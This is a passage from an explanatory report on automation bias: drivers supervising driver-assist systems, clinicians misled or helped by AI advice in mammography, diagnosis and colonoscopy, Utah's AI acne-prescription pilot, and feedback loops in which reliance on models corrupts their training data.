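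The regulator also quotes comma.ai's advertising, in which the company promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" but tells drivers in the fine print to stay alert and ready to take over. After one fatal crash in Louisiana, the company reported that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. If so, investigators will have to work out whether the fault lay in comma.ai's design or in someone else's changes to it.

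Even when outsiders know that an automated system was engaged in a crash, they often can't tell whether the driver was asleep, had just overridden it, or was watching closely and had no time to act. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes from federal filings, but the public versions are redacted. The NTSB has asked since 2017 for standard records of what automated systems do before a crash, but NHTSA dropped a planned rule on such records in 2025.

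### Taking the supervisor away

If people make poor supervisors, designers could stop asking them to supervise. Bainbridge held that when a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. Victor and colleagues similarly concluded that either a car's automation should not rely on the driver, or the driver must be certain that he has to stay active.

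Within its permitted area, a driverless car (Level 4) has to deal with a stopped vehicle by itself. It doesn't rely on a driver to pay attention, but it also has no driver to correct its mistakes, so its safety depends entirely on how well it drives.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose, using a round number for illustration, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on comparable roads. A driverless fleet that was exactly as safe would have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without one. A fleet would therefore need to drive about that far without a fatal crash before anyone could say, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Minor crashes are common enough to compare sooner, but a car that has few of them may still handle some rare and deadly situation badly.

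A fleet that works only on selected city streets should be compared with people driving on those streets, not with a national average that includes rural roads at night. Any average of human drivers also includes drunk ones, so a car that matches it may still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

Another option is to swap the roles and have the person drive while the car intervenes only in an emergency. The driver then stays in practice and has a reason to watch the road. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and a US rule will require it on most new cars from September 2029. The cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph.

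The NTSB calculated that if the Ford in San Antonio had started braking 45 metres before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. By one estimate, this would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. However, the rule sets no minimum speed reduction for cars travelling faster than 62 mph, so a manufacturer could comply with a system that brakes later.

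## Clinicians who work with AI advice

Large trials show that AI can help clinicians find more disease, but wrong advice also misleads them, including some with many years of practice. A radiologist can be misled even though she has more time than a driver to decide, and can compare a mammogram with an earlier one or ask a colleague.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

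| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong. Those readers had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA (2023), the radiologists' society that published the study.

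These percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals. The pretend AI system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have misjudged on their own, or how much the correct suggestions helped them.

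A system with a lower error rate would do less damage overall. If inexperienced readers kept the same accuracy rates for correct and incorrect advice, they would rate 62% of mammograms correctly with a system that is wrong 30% of the time and 77% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. But those rates might change, since rare errors are easier to miss.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* supplies the missing comparison for a different task. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to false alarms, but it does show that the alarms changed the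 inexperienced readers' minds.

An AI system can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the eye movements suggest that the same readers did worse with the system because they searched less where it had marked nothing.

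### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A language model gives a whole diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than an outline on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

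The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Blinded reviewers then scored each physician's reasoning. The group with unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

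The trial had no group working without the model, so part of that gap may reflect the absence of good advice. A physician who ignored a faulty recommendation and reasoned as well as she could alone might still score lower than one who received a correct answer. Sánchez also points out that everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it did not make physicians immune to faulty advice.

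In a larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw a signal of how reliable each recommendation was scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). Every physician received some wrong advice, so the trial doesn't measure the total harm from it. The gain suggests that the other physicians were using the advice badly, though part of the gain may have come from signals that encouraged physicians to accept good recommendations.

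Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which a wrong answer with a convincing explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice did lower physicians' accuracy, and the same advice harmed it about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

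In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into those more and less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians struggled to learn that the classification was wrong, even though they could have learned it from the treatment results. In a real clinic, the evidence is usually worse because results arrive late or not at all.

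### Trials that found benefits

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

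Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. An interval cancer is one that comes to light after a normal screening result and before the next screening, so it may be a cancer that the readers missed. These are the main figures, as Sánchez reports them:

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
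|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The 12% drop in interval cancers has an uncertainty range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

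Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments that used wrong AI suggestions. Its radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the program gave the scans a low score. Such cancers would tend to show up later as interval cancers, so the trial's results include much of that harm.

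The evidence on language models is less certain. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 did better on decisions about patient care but took longer.

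Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with real patients in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of the country's primary care. The tool used GPT-4o to review notes as an officer typed them and offer advice on diagnosis and treatment, with a green, yellow or red signal.

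Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Independent experts judged the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. Better plans may have little effect on outcomes within two weeks when many patients would recover anyway.

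The trial found no sign of harm, but its main analysis of 9,347 patients was too small to rule out rare harm. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, studies might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths.

Few studies measure whether patients recover. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86% reported positive results, but most measured short-term performance on a task. Sánchez adds that evidence of harm is weak partly because researchers usually design trials to detect benefit.

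### When advice helps and when it harms

Advice can correct a clinician's mistakes or spoil her right answers. Leaving aside changes that have nothing to do with the advice, the net change in her accuracy is

$$\Delta = S \times g - C \times b$$

where S is the share of cases in which only the system is right and C the share in which only the clinician is. The fractions of good and bad advice that she accepts in these cases are g and b, which are RAIR and 1 − RSR in the terms used earlier.

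Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100. The table uses invented figures to compare a system that is right in 90 cases with one that is right in 70, about the rate in the mammography experiment's test set. For each system, it covers errors that are independent of the clinician's and errors that overlap with hers as much as possible.

| System right in | Errors | Only system right | Only clinician right | Net change if she accepts 60% of good and 60% of bad advice | Net change if she accepts 60% of good and 30% of bad advice |
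|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cases | Independent | 18 | 8 | +6.0 | +8.4 |
| 90 cases | Overlapping | 10 | 0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 70 cases | Independent | 14 | 24 | −6.0 | +1.2 |
| 70 cases | Overlapping | 0 | 10 | −6.0 | −3.0 |

A clinician who can't tell good advice from bad gains from the better system and loses from the worse one, however much their errors overlap with hers. This is because, when g and b are equal, the net change in the formula is that fraction multiplied by the difference between the two accuracies. If she can tell good advice from bad, overlap matters, and she gains most from a system that makes different mistakes from hers.

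The same people could therefore do badly in an experiment with many wrong suggestions and well with an accurate system. But even a system that improves average performance may cause a few dangerous mistakes that the clinician would not have made alone.

Overlap between clinicians' errors and the AI's also makes it easy to overestimate over-reliance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. With AI, 93 of their diagnoses matched one of its errors. Of these, 81 had already been wrong without AI, and 12 had changed from right to wrong. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it almost eightfold.

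Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and sources offered by a language-model system called CORA, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

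Physicians could only partly tell good advice from bad. When CORA contradicted a physician's correct answer and none of its sources seemed to support its advice, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Physicians were using the sources sensibly, since CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support it, but this made its mistakes hardest to resist when a source seemed to support them.

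The order of reading also changes these fractions. If the clinician reads first, she searches the whole image before the system can direct her attention to one area or mark the image as clear. But she has also formed an opinion, and may dismiss a correct alert to defend it. If the system reads first, it can save work, as in MASAI, where its scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders with a language model, and physicians did better with either than with conventional resources. But physicians working with the AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

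### Good advice that clinicians reject

Chanda and colleagues' published counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They lost more correct answers to under-reliance than to over-reliance, keeping a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right and giving up a right answer in 17 where it was wrong. The questions came from existing medical question sets, some of which the model may have seen in training, so CORA's lead over physicians might be smaller with real patients.

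Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported a similar fault in a 2023 experiment with radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI finding strong enough to multiply the odds by nine should raise them to 9 to 4, a 69% chance. If she gives the finding half its proper weight, she multiplies by three instead (the square root of nine) and arrives at 43%. She may then conclude that the patient doesn't have pneumonia when the patient probably does.

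Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists did not account for the overlap between the program's evidence and their own. If both judgments rest on the same faint shadow, the program's agreement adds less than it seems to. A radiologist can therefore give the program too little weight when it disagrees with her and too much when it agrees.

Emergency doctors may also resist a correct alert about a collapsed lung. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 physicians in Türkiye, who gave their own opinion before seeing the program's result. The physicians missed a subtle collapse 339 times. After the program correctly outlined it, they chose to order a CT scan, which would settle the matter, in 211 of those cases but not in the other 128.

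Some of the 128 may have accepted the alert but seen no need for a scan, so the true share of rejected alerts could be lower than 38%. In about 30% of all response pairs, the two answers were also hard to reconcile. Every alert was correct, so the study can't show how often the same physicians would have followed a false one.

In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts during real consultations and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response unjustified in 71.6%. But they were not in the room, and an officer may have had a reason that wasn't in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Still, the amount of advice that officers rejected may help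 explain why the tool did so little for patients.

Dismissing alerts can also be sensible. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of the cases. A doctor who learned to ignore its alerts would usually have been right, though she couldn't have known how many cases it missed because she saw only one patient at a time. Her habit may cause harm later if she also ignores alerts from a better system.

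Senior doctors are sometimes the most resistant to AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians examined pictures of the inside of the ear. When they disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its recommendation 66% of the time, compared with about 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time. The experience that helps doctors reject bad advice can evidently also lead them to reject good advice, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases the professors misdiagnosed.

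### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Bainbridge warned that operators lose the skills a machine takes over. The best-known medical evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Sánchez cites a trial in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without, and another in which it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without.

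Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what happened when the AI was off. They used records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors had carried them out. Sánchez gives the results:

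| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once the doctors had been exposed to AI.

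The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers did not assign some centres to introduce AI and others to wait, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may vary with the season. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Data from centres without AI over the same six months would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

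Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the screen to mark one and searched less carefully when it didn't, much like the mammogram readers who spent less time looking at unmarked cancers. That habit might be easy to reverse, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Nobody followed these doctors long enough to tell which it was, or whether the effect lasted.

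Even if a loss of this size is real, AI could still benefit patients overall. Suppose detection rises by 14.4 points when the system is on, as in the first of the two trials, and falls by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group would then benefit if doctors used the system in more than about 29% of examinations. With the 8.8-point gain from the other trial, the threshold is 41%. This calculation combines results from different countries and treats all adenomas as equally important, although the gain in the first trial came mostly from small ones. The loss would fall on patients whose hospital has no such system or who are examined when it isn't working.

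### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that leaves the doctor out of most decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

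The early checks will catch common faults. This table gives the chance that a physician who recognises every bad prescription will see at least one:

| Bad prescriptions | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 sound prescriptions, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%, or one error in roughly 170 patients. That may be good enough for a mild cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can cause serious harm.

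These figures assume that the physician recognises every bad prescription. If she recognises only half, her chance of noticing, within the first 500 prescriptions, a fault that affects 1 patient in 1,000 falls from 39% to 22%. A long run of sound prescriptions may also make her less watchful. Her approval rate alone would not show this, and the same is true of programmers who approve an agent's commands. Inserting a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would show whether she was still reading closely, but someone would have to stop any she approved from reaching a patient.

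From the 101st patient on, the review can reveal a mistake but may come too late to prevent it. The weekly sample is best at catching large, sudden faults, such as a software update that makes 1 prescription in 20 wrong. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week (an invented number), she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong prescription in the first week. At the same rate, she would see an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 about once a year.

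She may miss some errors however many prescriptions she reads. If she sees only the information the AI collected, she can't know about a pregnancy that the patient didn't mention and the AI didn't ask about. If she reviews only prescriptions, she won't see patients whom the AI wrongly turned away. Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so the 500th patient could arrive before anyone knows how the first 100 have done. To learn whether patients do as well as they would with a doctor, Utah would have to track their results and compare them with those of similar patients who saw a doctor.

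## When people's reliance changes the training data

The physician who checks Utah's acne prescriptions also leaves a record of her decisions. If a developer trained the next version of the AI on that record, every prescription she approved would become an example of good prescribing, including any she approved too quickly.

### How a missed error becomes a label

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 900 of them and misses 100, and clinicians confirm every flag. The hospital records a patient as sick only if somebody makes the diagnosis, so its records depend on how many of the 100 missed cases the clinicians find for themselves:

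| | Clinicians find 70 missed cases | Clinicians rely on the model and find 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recorded as sick | 970 | 920 |
| Sick patients recorded as well | 30 | 80 |
| Share of recorded cases that the model flagged | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Share of all cases that the model flagged | 90% | 90% |

The model is equally good in both columns. When clinicians rely on it more, 50 more patients go undiagnosed and the model appears to improve by five percentage points. Its successor is then trained on records that label 80 sick patients as healthy. These errors are worse than random ones because they all concern patients whose illness the model had already missed.

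If s is the model's true sensitivity and d is the share of its missed cases that clinicians find, then

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{s}{s + (1 - s)\,d}$$

When d is zero, the result is 100% for any model that catches any cases. Comparisons between hospitals can mislead too. A model that catches 95% of cases, used by clinicians who find 70% of the rest, appears to catch 96.4%, so it looks worse than the 90% model does in the hospital where clinicians rely on that model.

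Medicine had this problem before AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose. A widely used model could spread the resulting blind spots to many hospitals at once.

### Simulations of the loop in intensive care

Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated how doctors' trust in a model can change its later training data in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Their model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctor believes it, the patient may get palliative care instead of treatment and die. The wrong prediction then looks correct in the records. To reproduce this effect, the researchers changed the labels of wrongly flagged patients from "survived" to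 "died" before each retraining.

The original model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. At every update, the researchers reset the model's threshold to hold this false positive rate at 20%, but this worked only on data that included the altered labels. When doctors always believed the model, the rate kept rising on a separate set of patients with unaltered labels.

Retraining barely changed the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how often a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients by risk. Retraining moved the line between "will die" and "will live" but kept that order roughly the same.

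Without the loop, a model that the researchers updated every year did better than one they never updated, but with the loop it did worse. Doctors who believed only some of the predictions slowed the damage from the loop.

In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) note that the same results hold when missed cases, rather than false alarms, alter the labels. They found that flexible neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. They also tried several methods of finding the corrupted labels, but none did better than chance on credit-risk data.

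Later versions of a model held up better when people caught a random half of its errors than when a stricter threshold halved the number of errors. The threshold removed only borderline errors, while people's corrections were spread across all the errors.

These simulations mostly describe a worst case. In the 2022 study, nearly every experiment assumed that each false alarm came true, as if no doctor ever questioned the model. The simulations are good evidence that the loop can do damage, but they don't show how fast that would happen in a hospital.

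Doctors' trust in a model can also make its decline harder to detect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who ignored a model, followed it in proportion to the predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below that. In one setting, greater trust substantially delayed the alarm because it left the monitor with more patients whose risks had changed little. In the other, trust made little difference and may even have triggered the alarm earlier.

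### Correct warnings that look wrong

An accurate model can also corrupt the data used to train its successor. If it warns that a patient is about to die and doctors save her, the record shows a high-risk prediction followed by survival. A developer who ignores the doctors' intervention will count the correct warning as a false alarm and train the next version to predict lower risk for similar patients.

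Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They set the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths and assumed that 5% of its correct warnings saved a life. After one retraining, the model would raise a false alarm for 73% of survivors (27% specificity), compared with 56% (44% specificity) when no warning had changed an outcome.

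Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which covers the published version. The main simulations also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classified as safe were harmed by neglect, so the lives saved may not explain the whole loss of specificity.

A model that works can make later models less accurate by changing their training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used one model to prevent kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those 404 patients survived instead, and the death-prediction model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

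A hospital could abandon a useful model because it appears inaccurate after launch. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They point out that if clinicians followed its advice closely, the apparent inaccuracy may be a sign that it works.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A harmful model can look better after launch, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the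 hospital withholds it from those who would benefit.

The following numbers are invented, with 100 patients in each group:

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with slow-growing tumours alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Patients with fast-growing tumours alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, so someone who monitored only the AUC would call the launch a success.

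A rising AUC doesn't always mean harm. The AUC would also rise if a hospital that had treated nobody began giving radiotherapy to a group that benefits from it and already has better prospects. Interpreting the change requires knowing whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, but a measure that fails there can't be trusted in harder cases.

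Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. If a model is well calibrated on both the old data and data collected after its launch, it has changed nobody's outcome and was useless for choosing treatments.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, and the retrained model puts the chance for such patients at zero. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's records can't show that it would now save such patients, because none of them received it.

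The hospital fails to learn from the outcome even if the prediction was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who would have died even with treatment may instead die because doctors acted on the prediction and withdrew it. The prediction did not change whether she died, but her death is not evidence that treatment would have failed.

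### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. In their theory, a model with settings θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once people start to use it. Retraining fits the next version to the data that the current one produced:

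$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here z is a case and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for predicting z badly. The expression gives the settings with the lowest average penalty. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model.

One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank starts by predicting 10% and sees 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. With more retraining, both figures approach 20%, where prediction and result agree. If the real rate were 10% plus 1.2 times the prediction, the bank would see 22%, then 36%, then 54%, and would never settle at a moderate figure.

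The general condition for settling is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the data must respond by less than one point for each point of prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that if the loss or the data fail to meet the theorem's assumptions, nothing guarantees that retraining will settle.

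These assumptions often fail in hospitals, because a small change in predicted risk can change whether a patient is treated. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 60% without treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. If a model predicts 60%, doctors treat these patients and 20% die. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating them and 60% die. If each version learns only from the latest data, this cycle continues indefinitely. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a stable model may not exist when treatment depends on a threshold like this. It also recounts a proof that a random mixture of successive versions can still be nearly stable if they are trained with a suitable algorithm. However, such a mixture could give different predictions for the same patient from one day to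 the next, which few doctors would accept.

A stable model can still be a bad one. The bank that settles on a 20% default rate predicts it perfectly, but its own interest rates cause half of those defaults. Perdomo and colleagues show that under some conditions a stable model is close to the best one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that this guarantee can be too loose to be meaningful, and they construct a case where the only stable model is the worst possible one.

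Their model has a single setting. With one choice of numbers, each retraining multiplies it by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero. Each version fits its training data as well as possible, but the loss after each launch rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches zero, the highest value it can take. This can happen in the example once ε exceeds half the limit for settling. The case is artificial, but it shows that a model can be bad even when retraining no longer changes it. To do better, a developer has to estimate how people will respond to a new model before launching it.

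### Learning from drivers' takeovers

Developers of self-driving cars sometimes want the training data to depend on the model. If a model learns only from recordings of good drivers, its training data has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. A small steering error takes the car somewhere no good driver would have been, where the model steers even worse. The expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the trip's length.

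Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The policy drives, at least part of the time, and a computer records the situations it gets into.
2. An expert labels each situation with what she would have done.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

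Under the right assumptions, mistakes then grow only in proportion to the length of the trip. The loop helps here because the expert labels every situation, whether or not the policy handled it well.

An expert finds it hard to say how far she would have turned the wheel when she isn't the one steering, and letting a bad policy keep driving is dangerous. Michael Kelly and colleagues therefore proposed HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger, in 2019. The expert watches and takes over when she thinks the car is getting into trouble, and the new labels come only from her own driving.

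This makes the training data depend on her attention. HG-DAgger learns nothing from a mistake she misses, though it doesn't treat her not intervening as approval. In 2020, Jonathan Spencer and colleagues introduced a method that also learns when the human doesn't take over, which it treats as a sign that the robot's behaviour was good enough. That assumption is reasonable for an attentive expert in a laboratory, but not for a driver who may be looking at a phone.

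Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes. An attentive driver takes over in 80 of these cases and a distracted one in 30. If the developer counts not taking over as approval, the attentive driver's log will contain 20 dangerous mistakes marked as approved, and the distracted driver's will contain 70. The distracted driver's car will also seem to need far fewer takeovers, just as the model in the hospital seemed to catch more of the disease.

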